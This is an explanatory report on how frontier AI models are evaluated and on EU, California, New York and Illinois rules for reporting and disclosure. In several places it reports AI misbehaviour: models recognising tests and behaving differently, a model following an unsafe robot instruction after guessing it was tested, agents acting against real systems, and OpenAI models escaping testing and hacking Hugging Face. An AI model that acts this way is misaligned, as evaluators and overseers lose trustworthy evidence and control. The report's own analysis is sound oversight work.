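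Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on a set of advanced mathematics problems by almost 12 percentage points on average. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens produced about the same gain on expert-level questions, though gains on both sets varied widely. On one software engineering benchmark and one medical benchmark, larger budgets added less than half a point. The most important result here is from cybersecurity, where all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so even this generous budget was too small to show their limit.

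Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. Larkfield increased its score by a quarter because outside experts had got that much more out of its previous model. If the new model makes better use of extra computing, last year's correction may be too small.

A larger token budget doesn't always improve a model's performance in an evaluation. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model improved only negligibly on a cybersecurity benchmark when given a much larger budget, perhaps because it used the extra tokens unproductively. A provider has to test several budgets to find out whether more tokens improve its own model's performance.

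Low scores can also come from software faults. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found 15 recurring kinds of failure. One benchmark stopped recording each answer at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so the software recorded a blank. Correcting this fault, the length limit and the method of extracting answers together raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. Under uniform settings across all the benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

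A provider that relied on the faulty score could have concluded in good faith that a capable model knew almost nothing about cybersecurity. Of the Code's rules, the requirement to have engineers inspect the results is the most likely to catch an error this large.

Behaviour scores also depend on the software around the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models on identical questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When the software split a task into parts and combined the results, two models' scores moved in opposite directions, with a difference of 35.6 percentage points between them. A provider therefore can't measure a model on its own and apply a standard correction for the product, which is a good reason for the Code's rule that tests must match the expected use.

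### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, or hide an ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference by asking them which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from evaluations and which came from real use.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. They did not measure whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

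Evidence on that question is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, includes an analysis of the models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of longer ones, in which the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of its other episodes. That difference could have other causes. For example, the tasks that looked artificial may also have been easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, then followed the instruction anyway.

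*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models which remark on being tested behave much as they otherwise would. It also cites experiments in which awareness of testing clearly affected behaviour, including one where researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. These findings may be compatible. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

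At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test. Neither of the Code's exceptions covers that situation, since the provider did find an evaluator. The provider would presumably have to treat the missing conclusion as a large uncertainty in its safety margin.

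A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a much bigger problem for behaviour tests than for capability tests. A model that takes over a network in a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it treated the network as real, but one that leaves its monitoring switched on may have done so only because it recognised the test. A provider should therefore put less weight on good behaviour in a test than on a demonstrated ability.

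### Trials with people

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public uplift trial in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave about half of them leading AI models as well as the internet. Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

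Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial provided little evidence about whether AI helped or hindered them. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making novices far less successful or more than doubling their chances. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

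On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so this kind of trial can also understate what a model offers a more practised user.

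A provider that ran only the laboratory trial could honestly report no significant uplift, while one that ran only the computer trial would report a fourfold increase. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Both trials used models from 2025, which the leading companies have since replaced several times, so neither result establishes how a model released today would perform.

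Most uplift trials have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several, including a laboratory trial with eight participants that reported "no evidence of uplift" and a pilot with five people in each group. If a model doubled participants' success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with five people in each group would detect the improvement only about 3% of the time, using a standard significance test at the 5% level.

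Larger trials take longer than companies usually wait to release a model. METR (2026) published lessons from the trial by Hong and colleagues, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. During the trial, AI companies launched four new frontier models. Companies typically plan to release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it, so even the Code's 20 business days would be a long wait for some of them. A trial like this one would not fit within those 20 days.

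METR's post therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. If a trial later showed that a model was more dangerous than expected, the company would tighten its safeguards. This compromise is sensible for models that stay on a company's servers, as long as the danger until the next trial is tolerable. It doesn't work for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the company can't recall the downloaded copies.

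### Can a weak test satisfy the duty?

On paper, a company that has signed the Code's safety chapter can't test far less thoroughly than its rivals. If rival providers run hacking tests with 50 million tokens, a company that stops at 1 million will struggle to describe its elicitation as state of the art. Companies outside the Code have a little more room to argue, but Article 55 also requires them to use up-to-date methods.

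It is harder to judge a test that is as good as anyone's but still proves little. The trial by Hong and colleagues can't fairly be called poor, but its result can't rule out a doubling of novices' chances. The Code addresses this by requiring a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. In principle, an uninformative test should therefore make a release harder to justify.

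Whether a safety evaluation satisfies the duty can depend on how the provider interprets a result that isn't statistically significant. Suppose a provider's limit for biological risk is a doubling of novices' success. If it treats "no significant uplift" as "no uplift", the figures from the trial by Hong and colleagues would let it pass. It would have passed even more easily with ten volunteers, because small trials rarely find a significant effect, so this reading rewards weak tests. If the provider must instead compare the upper limit of the trial's estimate, 2.62, with its threshold of 2, it fails and would need to recruit more people to pass.

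One objection to a strict rule based on upper limits is that it would block almost every release. Nobody can run 3 million independent attacks to show that a safeguard fails less than once in a million uses, and nobody will recruit thousands of novices for each new model. Providers would have to fill the gap with other evidence, such as monitoring, access restrictions and a gradual release, which seems reasonable to ask of them. A provider could state the upper limit and explain why the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, without the Commission fixing one number for every risk. The Code's wording supports this reading but doesn't state it explicitly.

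### Who is defining an adequate test

No official European standard fills the gap yet. China has gone further in one respect, by setting numerical pass marks for some tests.

Much of the practical work comes from government institutes, above all the UK's AI Security Institute, which built Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Zhang and colleagues used it to test models on their biology questions. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how a score changes with the computing budget, disclose the choices that affect it and compare models at matched budgets. Li and colleagues, who include two researchers from the institute, want evaluators to publish a measure of how well the model recognises that it is being tested beside each safety result. Following these recommendations would make a weak test easier to spot.

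The institutes are still learning how to run these tests safely. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK institute disclosed nineteen events, in ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. They also found that, in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its findings and only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical safety and evaluation. They call for evaluation evidence that countries can compare and review.

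An institute's recommendation has no legal force by itself, but it could gain some in Europe because the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations. If several leading providers began to publish scores at a range of computing budgets, the AI Office could reasonably ask any other signatory why its Model Report gave scores at only one.

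## What must a provider write down and report, and who may read it?

The AI Office could ask a signatory that question because it receives the Model Report. Neither a researcher who doubted the same score nor a hospital that uses the model would have a right to read the report. EU rules divide a provider's paperwork among four main documents with different readers.

| Document | Which providers owe it | Who can read it | When |
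|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except for open-source models without systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities | When they ask |
| Information for companies building on the model | All, with the same exception | Those companies | Once they intend to use the model in a product |
| Public summary of training content | All | Anyone | By the day the model goes on the EU market |
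| Model Report | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter, for models with systemic risk | AI Office | By the same day, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |

### Documents for officials and customers

The technical documentation must cover at least how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider must keep it up to date but does not have to send it to anyone until an authority asks for it. The Code's Transparency chapter provides a standard form for this documentation.

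The safety chapter requires makers of the most capable models to keep more records than other providers. They must write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and keep them for at least ten years after release. If Larkfield releases its model in November 2027, it must keep these files until at least November 2037. It must also keep records of its key decisions, but it doesn't have to gather them in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

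The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

A company that wants to build on somebody else's model is entitled to enough information for "a good understanding" of what the model can and can't do. The list in *Annex XII* of the Act starts with the model's intended tasks, the kinds of product it suits, the rules on acceptable use and how it works with other software. For example, a firm that wants to use Larkfield 2 in an assistant for hospital staff should be told if the model is unsuitable for calculating doses. It is less clear whether the firm should also be told how often the safeguards failed in testing, because the provider may protect its trade secrets. A firm that thinks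 it has been told too little can now complain through a channel that the AI Office opened for such companies.

### The public summary of training content

The training summary is the only document that every provider must publish, including providers of open-source models. They must use the Commission's template, which covers general information about the model, a list of data sources, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. Providers who train the model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a material change to the summary. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one.

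The European Commission explains that the summary is mainly for copyright holders and others whose rights the training may affect. A newspaper might use one to find out whether a company had copied its website. The template therefore has providers list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is seven pages long. It names OpenAI's crawler (the program that collects web pages), gives the years in which it collected them, and states that the training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens. But in the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists only types of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", so a newspaper could not tell from it whether its own site was included.

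Readers can learn little about safety from this document. It might help a biologist guess whether the model was trained on a lot of virology, but it contains no test results and no argument that the model is fit for release.

### What the AI Office gets in a Model Report

The safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Model Report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to explain how the company decided to go ahead. The company must also describe how it wants the model to behave, its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), and its safeguards and their limitations. It must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

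For each evaluation that matters to the risk, the report then explains the task, how testers scored it and how they tried to bring out the model's full ability. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which are an easy way to catch gross errors. Five samples would probably have revealed the software fault that recorded Qwen3.6's answers as blanks.

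If a model does something alarming in only 2% of runs, five random samples will all miss it about 90% of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). The company must add any particular run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but someone there has to notice it first. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

The company normally delivers the report by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately supplies an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the full test results.

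A company must revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that events, including those outside the company, have materially undermined the report's justification. If another laboratory published a testing method that doubled hacking scores, Larkfield might have to reassess its model even though the model had not changed. An incident or near miss involving a similar model could also require a reassessment.

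Even if no specific event requires an update, companies must update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They are exempt if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Once an update is approved, they must send it to the AI Office within five business days.

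### When something goes wrong

Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets reporting deadlines in days and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not list separately.

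| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

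The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Companies have more time to report a death than a power failure, probably because a broken grid or a stolen model can go on to cause much more damage within the week, so the authorities need to hear about it sooner.

Suppose criminals lock a hospital's files, and on 10 March 2028 the police show Larkfield that the attackers used its model. Larkfield must report by 12 March if the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible, by 15 March if the attack counts only as a cybersecurity breach, and by 20 March if a patient died but neither of those categories applies.

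The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. Larkfield can leave gaps as long as it records them. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If it reported on 12 March and resolved the incident on 1 May, it would owe an update by 9 April and the final report by 30 June. The final report must include the root cause, with the prompts involved and any safeguards that failed. Companies must keep the records for at least five years. Reporting an incident doesn't count as admitting fault.

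Signatories have to look for problems themselves in media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell customers and other outsiders where to report them.

The word "irreversible" could make the two-day deadline hard to apply. If the hospital restored its files from backups after four days, Larkfield could argue that the deadline never applied, even though surgeons had cancelled operations in the meantime. It may also not be clear before the deadline whether the damage is reversible.

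Companies have already had to decide whether real incidents were serious enough to report. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. According to the article, the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI did notify the EU about a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies had to report the Hugging Face incident but may not have to report future ones.

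The missing RubyGems report may have done little harm, since the AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. An incident that stayed inside a company's own computers would be more worrying, because the company might be the only one that knew about it and would also decide whether it was serious.

### System cards

The public usually has to learn about a model's safety from its system card, an account of tests, risks and safeguards that companies generally publish with a major release. The older term "model card" often refers to a shorter document of the same kind. Some cards run to hundreds of pages, but the company largely decides what goes into them.

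The safety chapter also requires a public version of the Model Report, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This version must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. A company could use its system card for this, but the card may be less detailed than the full Model Report. For example, the AI Office might read in the Model Report that an attack succeeded in 18 of 200 attempts, while the public reads in the card only that early testing led to improvements.

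*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the parts around it, such as login controls, logging and limits on how fast customers can send requests. It also finds that few cards record failures and fixes after release. Larkfield could release its model only because of its second filter and its vetting of security firms, so a card that omitted them would not accurately describe the product it sells.

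Providers sometimes publish model or system cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, when people were already using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. Neither company broke the EU AI Act, because its duties for these models hadn't started.

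### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that starts with a claim, such as "this reactor is safe to operate", breaks it down into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. For an AI model, a safety case has to explain why the test results, taken together, justify a release, while a system card can report the results without that explanation.

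The Model Report's justification is the closest thing to a safety case that the Code requires, but the chapter doesn't prescribe how the justification should be structured. A short safety case for Larkfield might claim that offering Larkfield 2 through the provider's own servers keeps the risk of ransomware attacks on hospitals acceptable. The argument could have five steps.

| Step | Larkfield's evidence | Where a reviewer could attack |
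|---|---|---|
| The model can't take over a well-defended network | No success in 30 attempts on a heavily defended simulation | Thirty attempts are too few |
| The safeguards stop nearly all misuse | Skilled attackers succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts | Criminals have more time than the testers had, and share what works |
| Criminals can't get a copy without the filters | Security measures designed to stop a group with €1 million | A foreign government could spend far more and leak the model |
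| Customers with access to the powerful tools won't misuse them | The company vets every security firm | A criminal could steal a vetted firm's password |
| If the first four steps hold, the remaining risk is acceptable | The 5% limit in Larkfield's own framework | No test can establish how much risk hospitals should bear |

The figures don't support the first step, although it looks the strongest because the model failed every time. Larkfield's allowance of two standard errors is zero here, because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when there are no successes. The proper 95% upper limit on the success rate, given 30 failures out of 30, is about 9.5%. Increasing that by Larkfield's usual quarter gives almost 12%, which is above the 10% threshold for Tier 3, so the framework would forbid the release.

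A reviewer who noticed this would stop the launch, but perhaps only briefly. If six more independent attempts all failed, the adjusted figure would fall to just under 10%.

The last step is harder to repair, because it rests on a value judgement. In a long report, a reader could easily miss that judgement in a sentence such as "residual risk is within our acceptance criteria". A reviewer can also object to what the table omits. For example, criminals might divide an attack among twenty accounts so that no single request looks suspicious. None of the five steps covers that, but the case would seem complete to anyone who checked only the evidence it cites.

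The people who write a safety case usually want the product to ship, so they have a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to state when their justification would no longer hold. A reviewer from outside the company, with time to invent new attacks, would address it better.

### How complete and timely are the disclosures?

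The broadest measure of what companies disclose about their main models is a yearly index that scores them out of 100. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and researchers prepared them for another six. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that those two shared nothing about their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce them.

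The 2025 index added questions and companies, so the fall is smaller than it looks. Differences between companies in the same year are better evidence. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, although IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

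*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and how its makers measured performance. Only about 60% described uses the model is unsuitable for, and about 20% addressed interpretability, or how well people can understand the model's inner workings.

The most detailed studies concern the EU's training summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the Commission's template into 242 checks. It scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights the scores by importance. It then averages them into one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether the people concerned can find and understand it).

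In January 2026, the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model with no statement of whether it was meant to be the official summary. The Swiss model Apertus scored 93% for transparency, against 33% for Phi-4.

More companies published summaries around 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Maynard, who compiles data on the summaries, had counted eleven models that had one by about mid-July. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries on 7 August. The lab, a research group in Dublin that includes Blankvoort and Pandit, later raised its count to 80 and identified another 46 models that appeared to need a summary and lacked one.

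The timing suggests that the prospect of fines made a difference, but doesn't prove it, because the counts come from different searches and some summaries are very hard to find. The lab found several only by accident, on pages with no obvious link to the model.

Many of the summaries were late. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, after the duty took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only a very brief description of the training data in the model's card, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary two months later. Google had published one by mid-July. Anthropic had no summary for Claude Fable 5, already its flagship model, when Maynard checked, but one appears in Anthropic's later list.

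Most of the summaries are also thin. The AI Accountability Lab graded 64 of them in *GPAI Training Transparency* and gave 15 an A or a B for transparency, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August, the lab complained that no provider had named the websites it scraped, and that most didn't say which version of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, they had used.

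A C from the lab doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, because the researchers count the template's optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that fill them in. High grades can also be easier for some companies to get. Bria AI, which trains its image models on licensed pictures, had much less to disclose than a company that scrapes the web. But the complaint about websites doesn't depend on the grading, because the template explicitly calls for that information.

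None of these scores measures safety. A company could describe a weak test in full and still get the highest score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results in a common format, warns that developers could present complete paperwork as proof of good testing.

Outsiders also can't score the full Model Reports, the most important documents, because only the AI Office has them. They have learned a lot about training summaries, which anyone can read, but they can't tell whether the justifications in the Model Reports are any better than the answers about websites.

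### What may a company keep secret?

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A rival could copy a training method from a full description, and a criminal could reuse prompts that got past the filters. As a compromise, companies following the Code show nearly everything to the AI Office and much less to everyone else.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The Act requires the Office to keep this information confidential, including trade secrets. A company may remove sensitive commercial information from the public version, along with anything that would make its safeguards less effective. It doesn't have to publish any version for a model that is similarly safe or safer.

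The training summary requires only limited disclosure. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that if a private dataset was obtained from a third party and not licensed from the rightsholders, providers have to name it only if its existence is publicly known or they choose to reveal it. For text, the template's highest size range is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a company that used 15 trillion ticks the same box as one that used 150 trillion.

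The exception for commercial information is the easier one to abuse, because a bad test result is also commercially sensitive. Larkfield's customers would surely want to know that attackers beat the first version of its safeguards in 9% of attempts, but disclosing this could hurt sales. The public version has to describe the results, but a "high-level" description can omit that figure.

Much of what a sceptical outsider needs to check a safety claim is of little use to a criminal. Larkfield could publish how many times its testers tried to get past the safeguards, how many attempts succeeded, how long the testers worked and what tools they had, without publishing their prompts. A statistician could then work out how high the true failure rate might be, while a criminal would learn only that the safeguards can fail, which is true of every model.

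This works less well for biological weapons. A list of the steps where a model helped novices most would help anyone planning an attack, and even a table of scores might show which steps are difficult. Here it makes more sense to let a few vetted experts see everything and publish their conclusions. The safety chapter partly provides for this by letting outside evaluators control publication of their findings, but only within their existing duties of confidentiality, so a company with a strict enough contract could still keep an unwelcome conclusion from the public.

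The chapter doesn't require companies to mark or explain what they remove, so readers of the public version may not know that something is missing. Only the AI Office can compare the two versions. California, which has its own transparency and incident reports, requires companies to explain their redactions.

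## What do California and New York require of frontier developers?

A small part of California's SB 53 covers redactions. A company has to explain them only as far as it can without revealing the secret, but it must keep the full version for five years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis traces the law to SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened a working group to design a policy for the most powerful models.

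California's and New York's laws both require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but neither law forbids a company to release a dangerous model.

### A framework the company writes and must follow

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics. These include the company's thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it takes account of national and international standards, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum level of detail.

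A company must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Nobody has to approve the change, even if it weakens the framework.

Suppose Larkfield were large enough for SB 53 to apply in full. If attackers beat its model's safeguards in 9% of attempts, the company could raise its limit on successful attacks from 5% to 10% on 1 November, release the model the next day and publish the new limit at the end of the month. The Attorney General could argue that the old limit, still on the company's website, applied on the day of release, and the statute doesn't make clear whether it did.

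California's Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a large developer violates its own framework or one of SB 53's main reporting rules. The law's penalty section doesn't mention frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although they also have duties under the law.

### Which dangers count

SB 53 is concerned with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

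- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. California's list omits harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU's Code always covers.

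Companies must report a "critical safety incident", which is one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or copies them out, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

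The fourth event doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It is the only one of the four that a company must report even if no one has been harmed.

These definitions are much narrower than the EU's. If thieves copied Larkfield 2 and nobody was hurt, the Code would give the company five days to report the theft, but SB 53 would not require a report. If criminals used the model to lock a hospital's files and one patient died, the Code's ten-day deadline would apply. California would probably not require a report, because one death is far below the threshold of 50 and the model was under the criminals' control. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face.

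### Reports to the public and the state

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

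A company does not have to publish a report on models it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is one of the few ways the state can learn about a model before the public has access to it, but the developer only has to summarize assessments it has made.

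Companies must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

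SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake in a system card isn't necessarily a violation.

### Employees who report danger

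The employee protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a danger or violation.

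If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a demanding standard. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

When someone files a report through a large developer's anonymous internal channel, the developer must update that person every month. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report does not see it.

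A software engineer who happened to see a dangerous test result might fall outside these new protections, because handling such risks isn't part of the job. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53. It is less clear that the general law would protect the engineer if the company had broken no law.

### New York's version

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was stricter. According to the government-relations firm MultiState, it would have prohibited developers from releasing models that they themselves had determined to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed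 to align it with California's law.

The amended act contains no such prohibition. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki. A requirement for independent audits was dropped during the negotiations, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes partly to heavy industry influence.

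New York's final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
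| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the supervising office accepts |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs |
| Protection for employees who report danger | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

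New York goes furthest beyond California in supervision. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, will run the system. From January, large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's significant owners and three people who can answer the government's questions. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or only $365,000 a year, though other penalties could be added.

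New York's office can also write rules, and may consider, for example, requiring more information after incidents or having companies send it their frameworks directly. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much smaller power, to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. If developers' frameworks turn out to be too vague, California's legislature would probably have to amend the law, while New York's office could try to fix the problem by regulation.

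New York is still setting up its AI oversight office. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the hire in September. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that registration opened on 10 November. Companies had about seven weeks from then to file.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still covered only these three states.

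The Illinois act, SB 315, takes effect on the same day as New York's. It combines New York's 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties with protection for whistleblowers. Its main addition is that large developers must commission an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They must also publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

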